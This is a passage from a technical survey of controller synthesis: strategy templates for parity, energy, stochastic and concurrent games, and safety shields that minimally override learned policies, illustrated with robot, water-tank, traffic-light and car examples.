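The fourth step differs from the earlier repair, which makes the robot avoid the vertex where the conflict appears. For the robot that could win by waiting in the hall, the fourth step would select the lab as the vertex to avoid. Raising the lab's priority from 2 to 3 in the second requirement makes both H→D and H→L co-live. Only H→H remains, so the extracted controller waits in the hall.

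Anand and colleagues implemented the negotiation in a tool called CoSMo and tested it on 2,357 simulated factories. In each, two robots moved through a maze with walls and one-way corridors. They compared CoSMo with an earlier tool, agnes, on 120 instances that required each robot to keep visiting one corner without colliding with the other:

| Result on the 120 instances | CoSMo | agnes |
|---|---|---|
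| Reported that no solution exists | 1.67% | 36.67% |
| Did not finish within 300 seconds | 0% | 13.34% |

CoSMo is complete, so only the 1.67% of instances for which it found no solution are unsolvable, and most of agnes's negative answers were wrong. When agnes found a solution, it was usually faster than CoSMo. The comparison excludes the many instances on which agnes crashed.

CoSMo's advantage was less clear when Anand and colleagues kept adding requirements. With only a few requirements, negotiation made CoSMo slower than GenZiel, which solves one central game for all of them. With many, a solution was less likely to exist, and GenZiel again quickly detected when none did. CoSMo was clearly faster when five or six requirements stayed fixed and a series of temporary ones were added and removed. This is closer to the situation of a factory robot with permanent duties and occasional errands.

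### More components and limited information

In *Strategy Templates*, Anand and colleagues extend the negotiation to any number of cooperating controllers. It still ends in polynomial time and finds a contract whenever one is possible, but the contract may now exclude some successful plays. Suppose a robot needs one of two other robots to keep opening a door. A single live group containing both helpers' edges would require only one of them to keep opening it. But the algorithm has to split the group to give each helper its own instructions, so each must keep opening the door even if the other already does.

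The overview also covers non-cooperative controllers. Each puts its own objective first and, if this doesn't put that objective at risk, tries to make the others fail. A controller can then rely on the others only where pursuing their own objectives happens to help it. Some games have a contract for cooperative controllers but none for non-cooperative ones. The full algorithm for the non-cooperative case may run forever, because the game graph can change in every round. A simpler version that keeps only the unsafe and co-live edges always finishes, but it can miss contracts that the full version would find.

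A controller may also be unable to tell some vertices apart while it runs. Anand and colleagues then combine the conditions of all the vertices where it might be. For example, if a robot can't distinguish two corridors, and turning left is unsafe in one while turning right is unsafe in the other, the combined template forbids both turns. This creates a conflict if there is no third option. The program can add the conflict to the original requirements and try again. This process always ends, but it may fail to find a controller even when one exists, because a successful controller may need to track the information it has in a way that the negotiation doesn't cover.

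*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) instead starts from contracts that engineers have already written, and automates two operations on contracts in GR(1) form. Composition computes the contract of a whole system from those of its parts. The quotient computes what a missing part must do so that the system meets a given target. The main example is an emergency-braking system with a safety supervisor, a vehicle and a component that predicts the distance to an obstacle. Composition produces a contract for all three that omits the commands they send each other. The quotient computes what the supervisor must guarantee, taking the vehicle as fixed.

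The difficult part is removing the internal signals from the formulas. An exact automata-based method can take exponential time, and its result may not be expressible in GR(1), or even in linear temporal logic. Narter and colleagues therefore use an approximation that is always sound and stays in GR(1). The resulting contract may have stronger assumptions about the environment, or weaker guarantees, than the exact one.

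## Templates for energy limits, chance and simultaneous moves

The conditions in a strategy template specify how often the controller takes an edge: never, only finitely often, or infinitely often. Researchers have extended templates to games with energy limits, chance and simultaneous moves. A robot with a battery needs rules that depend on its charge, because a trip to the lab may be safe on a full battery but not on a low one. When chance decides some moves, a risky edge may be acceptable once but not twice. When both players move at the same time, the robot may have to choose at random to win. Of the three extensions, only the energy version contains every winning strategy for more than a plain safety requirement.

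### The least energy an edge needs

In an energy game, every edge has a whole-number weight, the energy the controller gains or loses by taking it. An energy objective requires that the starting charge plus all the weights so far never falls below zero. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, give each edge an activation value, the least energy at which the controller can take the edge and still win. The controller may take an edge whenever its current energy is at least that value.

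Leave out the stairs and the pit, and let the robot gain 4 units when it leaves the dock. Waiting in the hall costs 1 unit, as does going from the hall to the dock. The way to the lab costs 2 units, and so does the way back. An algorithm called value iteration finds the activation values:

1. Give every edge the value 0.
2. Work out how much energy each vertex seems to need. If the controller moves there, this is the smallest value among the outgoing edges. If the environment moves there, it is the largest.
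3. Set the value of each edge to the need of the vertex it leads to, minus the edge's weight. If the result is negative, use 0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Replace any value above n·W by infinity, where n is the number of vertices and W the largest weight, ignoring signs.

| Round | D→H (+4) | H→D (−1) | H→H (−1) | H→L (−2) | L→H (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
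| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

A fourth round changes nothing. With 4 units in the hall, the robot may dock or wait, but it may not go to the lab. That trip needs 5 units: 2 to get there, 2 to come back and 1 to reach the dock. If the robot waits, it has 3 units left and may wait twice more before it must dock. If it docks immediately, it is back in the hall with 7 units and can afford the lab. (The model puts no upper limit on stored energy, so a robot with a small battery would need a further condition.)

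The infinite values mark edges that the controller can't safely take with any charge. If the dock door broke for good, the robot could only use energy, and the values would rise each round until they passed the limit of 12. The limit is safe because if the controller can win from a vertex with some starting charge, it can win with a starting charge of n·W. The algorithm takes O(nmW) time for m edges. The running time depends on W itself, so measuring the same battery in units a thousand times smaller can make the computation take a thousand times longer.

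These templates are maximally permissive, so every winning strategy follows them. A strategy that takes an edge with less energy than the edge's activation value loses, because the environment can then drain the battery whatever the controller does later. An energy objective is a safety requirement on the vertex and the charge together, because a battery that runs out does so after finitely many moves. On this graph it also makes the robot keep docking, with a deadline already contained in the specification, whereas with a plain docking requirement the designer would have to invent one.

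A program can extract a memoryless controller by choosing an edge with the smallest activation value at each vertex, which here means always going to the dock. It can also have a planner rank the moves while the robot runs, then choose the highest-ranked move the robot has enough charge for. If some edges fail, the values of the others stay correct as long as each controller vertex keeps at least one of its smallest-value edges, so losing the route to the lab requires no recomputation. If a vertex loses all its smallest-value edges, value iteration can restart from the old values, because removing a move never lowers a value.

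### Long-run averages

A mean-payoff objective is more lenient than an energy objective. It requires only that the average weight per move is at least zero in the long run, so the total may dip below zero for a while. Anand and colleagues use the same activation values for mean-payoff objectives, and a strategy follows the template if it respects these values from some large enough starting charge. Every strategy that follows the template wins, and the template contains every winning strategy with finite memory, but it can miss winning strategies with infinite memory.

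Finite memory limits how much energy a winning strategy can lose. Combining the strategy's memory states with the game's vertices gives a finite graph. If that graph contained a reachable loop with a negative total, a play could repeat the loop forever and its average would be negative. A winning strategy therefore has no such loop, so its losses stay within a fixed bound that a large enough starting charge can cover.

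With infinite memory, the robot can lose an unlimited amount of energy, but more and more slowly. A round in which it leaves the dock, waits in the hall three times and returns takes five moves and leaves the charge unchanged. In phase k, the robot makes k such rounds, with one extra wait at the end. After k phases it has lost k units over more than 5k²/2 moves, so the average loss per move tends to zero and the robot wins. But any starting charge eventually runs out, so the strategy doesn't follow the template.

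### Two resources at once

An engineer can join two of the original templates by putting their edge conditions into one list, but joining two sets of activation values can fail even when some controller meets both requirements. A robot might have a battery and a coolant tank. Each step at station A adds a unit of charge and uses a unit of coolant, while each step at station B does the reverse. Driving between the stations uses one unit of each.

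The robot can keep both long-run averages at zero by staying longer at each station on every visit, so that driving takes up a shrinking share of its time. But no strategy follows both the battery template and the coolant template, because each allows only a bounded loss of its resource. The sum of charge and coolant falls by 2 with every drive and never rises, so a robot that keeps driving eventually breaks at least one of the bounds. If it stops driving, it uses up one resource at the station where it stays.

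For several mean-payoff objectives, Anand and colleagues therefore compute a single strategy instead of a template. Their program shrinks the graph until the controller can win each objective on its own from every remaining vertex, then combines one strategy per objective into a strategy with infinite memory. Strategies for energy objectives cannot always be combined this way. For example, the robot with two stations can keep either resource from ever running out, given enough at the start, but not both.

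### Mixed templates without live groups

A parity objective can cause the same trouble as a second resource, since a standard translation turns it into a mean-payoff objective. To combine an energy or mean-payoff objective with a parity objective, Anand and colleagues use mixed templates, which contain activation values, unsafe edges and co-live edges but no live groups. At each vertex where an edge of a live group starts, the program marks the other outgoing edges as co-live, unless they also belong to the group, and then deletes the group. The live group {H→D} becomes two co-live edges, H→H and H→L. The robot may still wait or visit the lab finitely often, but from some point on it must go straight to the dock every time it is at H.

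This loses a lot, because a conflict-free mixed template always contains a memoryless strategy and so can't represent any requirement that needs memory. For example, it can't represent the task of the robot that must keep visiting both the dock and the lab forever, because the conversion would make all the robot's edges out of the hall co-live. Co-Büchi objectives lose nothing in the conversion, since their templates have no live groups. Neither does a task that the robot has to complete only once, because an engineer can express it as a co-Büchi objective by changing the graph so that the play stays at the goal after reaching it.

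The conflict check is also stricter than before. A mixed template has a conflict at a vertex if all the edges with the lowest activation value there are unsafe or co-live. The robot may be able to take the other edges without running out of energy only because it can take one of the lowest-value edges later, just as it can wait in the hall only because it can still dock. To repair a conflict, the program gives the lowest-value edges an infinite activation value, restricts the game to the vertices that remain winning for both objectives and computes both templates again.

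The repair can discard an edge that a robot needs only once. Suppose the robot is in a workshop, where each wait uses one unit of energy. A corridor that takes no energy to cross leads to a bay where the robot can stay forever without using energy, but it may visit the corridor only finitely often. The edge into the corridor is co-live and has activation value 0, while waiting has value 1. The program reports a conflict and removes the corridor. Waiting alone would drain the battery, so the program marks the workshop as lost, although the robot could cross to the bay. Anand and colleagues describe a three-vertex game in which their method fails this way.

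They tested a prototype, QuanTemplate, on 245 mean-payoff games derived from SYNTCOMP. No competing algorithm had been implemented, so for comparison they implemented a complete method by Chatterjee and colleagues, which handles a mean-payoff and a co-Büchi objective together. When they added five co-Büchi objectives one after another, QuanTemplate was sometimes slower on easy games but about 10,000 times faster on the hardest. The complete method had to start again after each addition. Even so, its worst-case bound, O(nmW), is no worse than QuanTemplate's O(n²m + nmW).

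To see how much the method misses, Anand and colleagues chose random sets of vertices that the play had to stop visiting:

| Share of vertices to avoid eventually | Games in which QuanTemplate missed part of the winning region |
|---|---|
| 25% | 10 of 245 |
| 50% | 30 of 245 |
| 75% | 28 of 245 |

That is about 9% of the runs across all three settings. Failures were more common in games that needed many rounds of repair, but few games did. In a separate test, random controller edges were deleted until an activation value changed. Even after many deletions, most games still had the lowest-energy edges they needed.

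### When chance decides some moves

A stochastic game adds vertices where the next edge is random, with fixed probabilities. The controller wins almost surely if the specification holds with probability one whatever the environment does. Suppose the door between hall and dock is blocked, and the robot can reach the dock only by a lift, K, which takes it to the dock or back to the hall with equal probability. If the environment controlled the lift, it could return the robot to the hall every time. Because the lift is random, a robot that keeps taking it reaches the dock infinitely often with probability one, although it is still possible for the lift to return it to the hall forever.

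Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, keep the three edge conditions and change how a program computes them. For parity objectives, they replace each random vertex by a gadget, a small group of ordinary vertices at which the two players stand in for chance. With priority 2 on the dock and 1 elsewhere, the environment has two options at the lift:

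- It chooses the exit itself, but the play then passes a vertex of priority 2, as if the robot had docked.
- It lets the controller choose the exit.

If the environment keeps sending the robot back to the hall, the play meets priority 2 infinitely often and the controller wins. If the environment eventually leaves every choice to the controller, the robot docks. The gadget thus has the effect of chance, which keeps the robot from the dock forever with probability zero. The program runs the ordinary parity algorithm on the enlarged game and drops the conditions that concern only gadget edges. For the robot, this gives the live group {H→K}.

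The paper's separate algorithm for Büchi objectives doesn't find this group. It looks for controller vertices with an edge into a set from which every play almost surely reaches the goal. The lift isn't in that set, because it may return the robot to the hall, where the robot could wait forever. The algorithm therefore stops without recording any live group, and its template allows the robot to wait in the hall forever. An engineer would do better to express the requirement as a parity objective and use the gadgets.

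*Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games*, an extended version by the same three researchers, also covers positive winning, which requires only a probability of winning above zero. The templates are not maximal for either almost-sure or positive winning, because games without random vertices are a special case of stochastic games, and templates for progress objectives are already known to exclude some winning strategies in those games.

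Phalakarn and colleagues also want controllers that sometimes use co-live edges, which the original extraction deletes. Their controller picks each edge with probability proportional to its weight, and all weights start at 1. Each use of a co-live edge multiplies its weight by a number α below 1, and each use of a live-group edge multiplies its weight by a number β of at least 1. They argue that, with probability 1, the controller uses co-live edges only finitely often.

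This argument has a gap. In the example of the hall with a door to the dock, suppose H→L is co-live, α = 1/2 and β = 1. The robot goes to the lab with probability 1/3 at first, 1/5 after one trip and 1/9 after two. The probability stays the same between trips, so the robot needs only 3, then 5, then 9 hall visits on average to make the next trip. The trips become rarer but never stop. A β above 1 helps in this hall, since every docking makes the lab less likely, but it doesn't help at a vertex without a live group. Lowering the probability at every hall visit, for example to 1/2ⁿ at the nth visit, does work. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the robot almost surely stops going to the lab.

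### Success with at least a given probability

Sometimes no controller succeeds with probability one, or an engineer accepts some risk in exchange for speed. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory robot that starts at one of two locations with equal probability. From each, it can take a safe path to the factory or a risky one on which it gets stuck with probability 0.5. It must succeed with probability at least 0.75.

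Edge conditions can't describe this requirement well. Marking the risky edge co-live has no effect, because the robot chooses a path only once. Marking it unsafe at both locations would be needlessly strict, and leaving it unrestricted would let the success probability fall to 0.5. The choices at the two locations also depend on each other, because the robot may always take the risky path at one location if it never does so at the other.

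Baier and colleagues use a certificate, which assigns to each vertex a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a risk budget. It has to meet four conditions:

- A vertex outside the region where the robot can still succeed has the number 1.
- The starting vertex has at most 1 − λ, where λ is the required probability of success.
- No move of the environment raises the number on average.
- At each of its own vertices, the controller chooses probabilities that don't raise the number on average.

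For λ = 0.75, one certificate assigns 0.25 to the starting vertex and both locations, 0 to the factory and 1 to the place where the robot gets stuck. If the robot takes the risky path with probability p, the expected value afterwards is 0.5p, which must not exceed 0.25, so p can be any value up to 0.5. The robot can choose a new p each time it runs and doesn't have to coordinate its choices at the two locations.

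A different certificate could assign 0.5 to the first location and 0 to the second. The robot could then always take the risky path from the first but never from the second. This strategy would also succeed with probability 0.75, but the first certificate excludes it. A designer therefore has to decide how to divide the permitted risk between locations. Baier and colleagues make this choice with a linear program that maximises the total freedom over all the controller's vertices, or only over those where the designer expects to need it.

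Once the robot in the example arrives, it must maintain the machines infinitely often and enter a radiation area only finitely often, which the certificate alone doesn't ensure. Baier and colleagues therefore add an almost-sure template of the kind that Phalakarn and colleagues compute. The certificate keeps the play inside the region with probability at least λ, and the template ensures that almost every play that stays there meets the parity objective. The multi-strategies of Dräger and colleagues also bound probabilities, but they use no memory and don't cover parity objectives.

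The computation starts from one memoryless strategy that meets the threshold and generalises it. The result can contain strategies with infinite memory, but in general it depends on the starting strategy. It does not depend on the starting strategy when the goal is a globally optimal strategy, which achieves the highest possible probability from every vertex. In that case, every strategy that follows the resulting certificate and template is globally optimal. At least one such strategy always exists, but the certificate and template may exclude other globally optimal strategies.

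### Two robots that move at the same time

In a concurrent game, both players choose an action at once, and the pair of actions determines the next state. Turn-based games model two robots in one room poorly, since neither robot waits for the other to finish. In their 2026 paper on concurrent games, Anand and colleagues describe two robots on a small grid, each moving clockwise or anticlockwise. The controlled robot has to get into a green area alone.

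In the states from which the controlled robot can succeed directly, exactly one of its directions works against each direction of the other robot. If it follows a fixed plan, an opponent that knows the plan can always choose the direction that defeats it, so the robot has to randomise. If it goes clockwise with probability p, its chance of success on each attempt is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, whatever the opponent does. With p = 1/2, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and the robot almost surely gets into the green area eventually.

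A live group must therefore require more than using some edge. For every opponent action that allows progress, the controller has to give positive probability to the actions that achieve it. Even this isn't enough if the probabilities shrink too quickly. Suppose the robot goes clockwise with probability 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, while the opponent always moves so that only clockwise works. The probability that the robot ever succeeds is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

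Anand and colleagues express both kinds of recurring condition through sums over time:

| Condition | Turn-based template | Concurrent template |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | never take the edge | give the action probability 0 |
| Co-live | take the edge finitely often | keep the total probability of the action finite |
| Live group | take some edge of the group infinitely often | make the guaranteed probabilities of progress add up to infinity |

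For a live group, the sum adds up the probability of progress at every visit to the group's states, assuming the opponent picks the action that makes progress least likely. A probability of 1/n on the nth visit is still enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. The rule also shows a second weakness in the weighted extraction for stochastic games. If a vertex has two live groups and β is above 1, each use of an edge makes its next use more likely, so the robot ends up using one of the edges only finitely often.

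When moves are simultaneous, co-Büchi templates need live groups as well as co-live edges. In a turn-based game, co-live edges are enough to bring the play into a region where it can stay, because the controller can use up all the moves that delay getting there. Against a simultaneous opponent, the controlled robot may have to keep randomising until it reaches the green area, and then stay there. The template therefore requires the robot to keep trying to enter while it is outside the area, and makes both directions of travel co-live inside it.

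Only the safety templates are maximally permissive. The templates for Büchi and co-Büchi objectives exclude some winning strategies but always contain at least one. The paper doesn't cover parity objectives. Templates combine as in turn-based games, except that each live condition must still have a helpful action against every relevant move of the opponent. If there is no conflict, the controller can choose at random, without memory, among the actions that are neither unsafe nor co-live. In tests on games adapted from SYNTCOMP, conflicts were rare and most combinations succeeded.

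Anand and colleagues also used the two robots to test adaptation during a run. The opponent chose its direction with fixed probabilities that the controlled robot didn't know. The robot estimated them from the moves it saw and shifted its own probabilities accordingly, while still following the template. It reached the green area much faster than it did without adaptation.

If the opponent picks one direction 90% of the time, a robot that chooses evenly between the two directions succeeds on half of its attempts. A robot that gives probability 0.9 to the direction that works against the usual move succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so it needs about 1.2 attempts on average instead of 2. But if the opponent notices and changes its habit, the success rate can fall to 0.1, which raises the average to ten attempts. The robot still eventually succeeds with probability one,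 because the template requires it to keep trying both directions.

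## Building a safety shield that interferes as little as possible

A safety shield lets an existing policy, called the nominal policy, choose actions and overrides it only when its next action could make it impossible to guarantee safety. The nominal policy may be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, or a purchased component without source code. The shield doesn't have to analyse the policy, because it only checks each proposed action against a safety game solved in advance.

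### From a safety game to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a shield for a learned policy in four steps:

1. Model the policy's surroundings as a finite graph that keeps only what matters for safety. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the surroundings might do.
2. Combine the model with an automaton that detects violations of the safety requirement. This gives a game in which the controller chooses actions and the environment chooses what happens next.
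3. Compute the winning region W by repeatedly removing lost vertices.
4. In each state of W, permit the actions that lead back into W whatever the environment does.

A pre-shield applies the result before the policy chooses, by offering it only the permitted actions. A post-shield applies it afterwards, passing on a permitted action unchanged and replacing any other action with a permitted one. For the requirement "never enter the pit", when the robot is in the hall, a pre-shield offers the policy only the choice of waiting, going to the dock or going to the lab. A post-shield intervenes only if the policy chooses the stairs, and replaces that choice with one of the three permitted moves.

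Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the steps with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, so a learning algorithm is used to find an energy-efficient way to run the tank.

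The game for this tank has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could add six litres. It also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because the tank could then run dry before the valve may open again. Neither limit appears in the requirement. The model omits the heater, so the shield stays the same size however complicated the heating is.

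### Before or after the policy

During training, a pre-shield makes the learning problem smaller by removing unsafe actions, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a different list of actions at every step. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm and with policies that are already trained. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a post-shield's corrections can bias what a policy learns, because the action that earns the reward may not be the one the policy chose.

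Suppose the policy chooses the stairs, the post-shield sends the robot to the lab instead, and the delivery there earns a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the policy. The algorithm can punish choosing the stairs, so that the policy learns to avoid them without the robot ever falling. Or it can credit the stairs with the reward from the lab. The policy may then choose the stairs more often, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps redirecting the robot. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, since even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

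Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranking of actions instead of a single action. The shield carries out the first permitted action in the ranking. If the ranking is stairs, lab, dock and the stairs are forbidden, the robot goes to the lab. A shield with a fixed replacement might have made it wait, even though the policy's second choice was permitted.

### Why a shield should leave most actions alone

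A shield that replaces every action with "wait" keeps the robot out of the pit whatever the policy does. Cano Córdoba (2025) points out in *Towards Responsible AI* that any correct controller gives a correct shield that ignores the policy and follows the controller. Correctness alone therefore can't distinguish a useful shield from one that makes the policy pointless. The same problem arose in supervisory control with supervisors that prevent everything.

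A policy often reflects knowledge that the specification lacks. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traffic-light controller at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller may coordinate with other junctions, respond to pedestrians' buttons and adjust to the weather. The critical rules cover none of this and only forbid, for example, green lights on both roads at once. If a shield makes a change the rules don't require, it may undo something the controller does well.

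Unnecessary blocking also limits what a policy can learn. A shield that blocked both the stairs and the lab would keep the robot just as safe, but the robot could never learn that deliveries to the lab earn the most.

Requiring minimal interference also helps keep the shield separate from the policy. If the shield blocks only what safety requires, it depends only on the safety requirement and the model, so engineers can change the rewards or retrain the policy without changing the shield. Bloem and colleagues suggest that a certification body could then examine the shield, or the program that generates it, instead of the whole design. A shield that was also designed to choose good actions would need to be examined again whenever the criteria for a good action changed.

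### Measuring the deviation over time

Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis with hardware in mind. Earlier methods for enforcing rules on running software could stop a program or delay its actions until they proved harmless. But a circuit must produce an output at every clock tick, so its shield must correct a bad output immediately, without knowing what comes next.

One definition of minimal interference compares two quantities. The first measures how far the shield's outputs differ from the design's, and it grows with every changed output. The second measures how badly the design violates the specification. The first must never exceed the second, so the shield leaves the outputs unchanged if the design makes no mistakes, and makes only small corrections if the mistakes are small.

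Bloem and colleagues limit how long a correction may last. A k-stabilizing shield may change the outputs for at most k consecutive steps, starting with the step where the design makes a mistake. If the design makes a second mistake before the recovery is over, the shield still enforces the specification but no longer limits its changes. The program starts with k = 1 and raises k until it finds a shield.

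The traffic light shows why k depends on which correction the shield chooses. The rules forbid two green lights and require a moment when both roads are red before green passes from one to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and a faulty design turns both lights green. The shield can turn only the highway red, or it can turn both roads red. If it turns only the highway red and the design next gives green to the highway alone, the shield has to change that output too. Turning both roads red is enough to finish the correction in one step, because any correct next output can then pass unchanged.

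The shield also can't determine which correct output the design should have given, so it continues from every state that a correct output could have led to. It reports a second mistake only if the next output fits none of these states. Tracking sets of states makes the computation exponential in the size of the automaton, but the automaton for the crossing rules is small. Bloem and colleagues' prototype found a shield with k = 1 for these rules in a fraction of a second, and the resulting circuit had 41 logic gates and five memory cells.

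### Comparing which actions a shield blocks

Cano Córdoba compares shields by where they interfere, not by how long a correction lasts. For a given policy, a shield's interference set contains every history after which the policy might choose an action that the shield would block or replace. A shield that lets every action through has an empty interference set but is usually incorrect, whereas one that follows a fixed controller is correct but has a large interference set for most policies. Cano Córdoba calls a correct shield minimally correct if, for every policy, its interference set is a subset of every other correct shield's interference set.

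For a safety requirement, the maximally permissive strategy "stay in W" provides such a shield. It blocks exactly the actions that can lead outside W, where safety can no longer be guaranteed. Every correct shield must block these actions. The shield never changes a policy that is already safe against every environment. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) applies the same idea to systems with disturbances, where an intervention is necessary if, without it, a disturbance could push the system out of the region where the shield can keep it safe.

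The comparison works only for histories that both shields allow, a restriction missing from Cano Córdoba's proof. Suppose the lab had an open window above the pit, and the policy always headed for it. The minimally interfering shield lets the robot into the lab and then blocks the window. A stricter shield that never lets the robot into the lab needs no rule for the window, so its interference set need not include blocking it. Without the restriction, neither set then contains the other. If the lab had ten such windows, refusing entry once could prevent ten later corrections.

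Cano Córdoba also corrects an earlier definition, which required a shield not to interfere with any run that happened to stay safe. For example, a robot that takes the stairs may return to the hall by luck. The shield would have to permit that trip, even though the shield can't know in advance how the trip will end. Interference sets avoid this problem because a correct shield has to prevent every possible violation, even when the run would have stayed safe by luck.

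Under the new definition, a minimally correct shield may not exist for progress requirements, just as a largest winning strategy may not. If the robot has to dock at least once, a correct shield has to set some deadline, and it then intervenes unnecessarily when a policy would have docked by itself one move after that deadline.

### Fewest interventions or lowest cost

Interference sets also treat every intervention alike. They determine when a post-shield must act, but not which permitted action it should choose.

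Suppose the policy chooses the stairs every time the robot is in the hall, and a designer rates each forced wait at a cost of 1 and each forced trip to the dock or the lab at 3. Two post-shields block only the stairs but replace them differently:

| Replacement for the stairs | Interventions in ten moves | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| wait in the hall | 10 | 10 |
| go to the dock or the lab | 5 | 15 |

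The first shield makes the robot wait, which leaves it in the hall on the next move, so the shield has to act again. The second shield makes the robot leave, and the policy makes no mistake during the move the robot needs to come back. The second shield therefore intervenes half as often, but it has a higher cost. Their interference sets are identical because both shields act after the same histories, and they differ only in how often those histories occur.

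*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports the same conflict in a cruise-control example. Its post-shield first chose replacements at random among the permitted actions. The choice of replacement was then optimised for different goals over 4,000 training episodes:

| How the shield chose replacements | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
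| to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| by the policy's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

Minimising the cost lowered it by 5% but raised the number of interventions by 29%. Following the policy's preference did slightly worse than random choice on both measures, so the policy's ranking isn't always the best guide. A pre-shielded policy, trained with the shield already in place, had a cost of 6,912, 39% below the random baseline. In this example, a designer who could still retrain the policy would gain much more from doing so than from improving the replacements. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* describes choosing the best replacement as an open problem.

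If interventions are penalised rather than ruled out, a shield can also override safe actions to improve performance. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes quantitative shields, which minimise a weighted long-run average of two penalties, one for interfering and one for poor performance. In its example, a controller sets the traffic lights of a whole city to reduce waiting times. When traffic from one direction is unusually dense, a shield at a single junction may reduce waiting times further by changing the controller's commands.

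The relative weight of the two costs then determines how much the shield does. With a low weight on interference, the shield takes over much of the controller's work, and with a high enough weight it never acts. The cost of interference can also depend on the past. For example, a second change in a row can have a higher cost than the first, which favours short corrections.

Optimising a weighted average does not guarantee safety, because good performance elsewhere can outweigh a violation. A designer who needs both safety and good performance should first restrict the choice to permitted actions, then minimise the cost among them. Cano Córdoba's fairness shields do this for a series of decisions about people, such as accepting or rejecting applicants. They strictly enforce a limit on bias between groups and, within that limit, minimise the cost of changing the original decisions.

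### Shields during training

According to Pranger and Könighofer, the theory of shields was well developed, but few reinforcement learning researchers used them. Tempest, the only synthesis tool they knew of for probabilistic environments, ran from the command line, and users had to connect its output to their training programs by hand. Pranger and Könighofer therefore wrote TempestPy, a library that computes a shield and attaches it to a Python training program.

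TempestPy works with probabilities, so it needs a threshold for what counts as safe. The risk of an action is the probability of an eventual violation if the policy takes that action now and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield permits every action whose risk is at most a chosen threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, it permits only the least risky ones. For a post-shield, the user decides how to replace a blocked action, for example by always braking or by taking the safe action that the policy rates highest.

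Pranger and Könighofer trained policies in two small grid worlds and averaged the results over five runs:

- In the first, the policy has to reach a goal without slipping into lava, and slippery tiles push it off course with probability 0.1. Shields with δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 kept it at a distance from the lava. Both led to high rewards early in training, with only a few accidents. Without a shield, the policy also reached a reasonable reward, but it went on slipping into the lava throughout training.
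- In the second, an opponent patrols the grid and may catch the policy's agent. A shield with δ = 0 treated the opponent as hostile, and the shielded policy quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded policy never learned to avoid the opponent and kept earning low rewards.

The second result shows that a shield can improve performance as well as safety, because the policy doesn't have to learn avoidance on top of the task. However, the conditions in both tests favoured shielding. The library generated the shield's model directly from the grid world, so the model was exact, whereas models of physical robots rarely are. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small models.

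The threshold applies to each action, not to the whole run. Suppose a robot walks beside the lava for 100 steps, with a 1% chance of slipping in at each step, and could always step away safely afterwards. A shield with δ = 0.01 permits every step, but the chance of an accident during the walk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The risk budgets of Baier and colleagues avoid this because they limit the risk of the whole run. The difference disappears when δ = 0.

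### Acting at the last moment

The strongest practical complaint about minimal interference is that the shield acts late, which follows from the definition. Bloem and colleagues prove that an optimal shield can't change an output as long as the design could still avoid a violation. The shield therefore does nothing while a policy approaches a violation, and is then limited to the corrections that are still possible.

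Suppose a car can move up to four cells per step towards a wall, and cell 16 is the last safe cell. The car starts at cell 0, and its policy always chooses to move four cells. A shield that only forbids hitting the wall permits the moves to cells 4, 8, 12 and 16, and then makes the car stop. This shield interferes as little as possible, but it takes the passengers from full speed to a standstill in a single step.

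Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, treat this as a fault in the specification. A car one metre from a wall is safe if parked but in great danger if moving fast, so a requirement about position alone is not enough. They let designers also limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

Suppose the car's speed may change by at most one cell per step. The shield can then permit a move of four cells only if at least six cells remain afterwards for moves of three, two and one. It must therefore first intervene at cell 8 instead of cell 16. If the shield always chooses the fastest permitted move, the car's moves are 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and it stops exactly at cell 16. The shield intervenes five times instead of once, but it is still minimally interfering because the stricter requirement makes each intervention necessary.

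The additional limits require memory. Speed depends on the last two positions, acceleration on the last three and jerk on the last four. In general, a limit of order k involves k + 1 consecutive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield needs to remember only the last k positions, because the next position supplies the remaining value, and that some requirements need all k.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with k. For 10,000 positions there are 10¹² sequences of three, although only 6.25 million can occur if the car can reach at most 25 positions in one step. Cano and colleagues reduce the work further by handling the limits in order. They first find the safe positions, then examine speeds only for moves that end in one, then examine accelerations only for moves with a safe speed, and so on. This produces the same maximally permissive shield.

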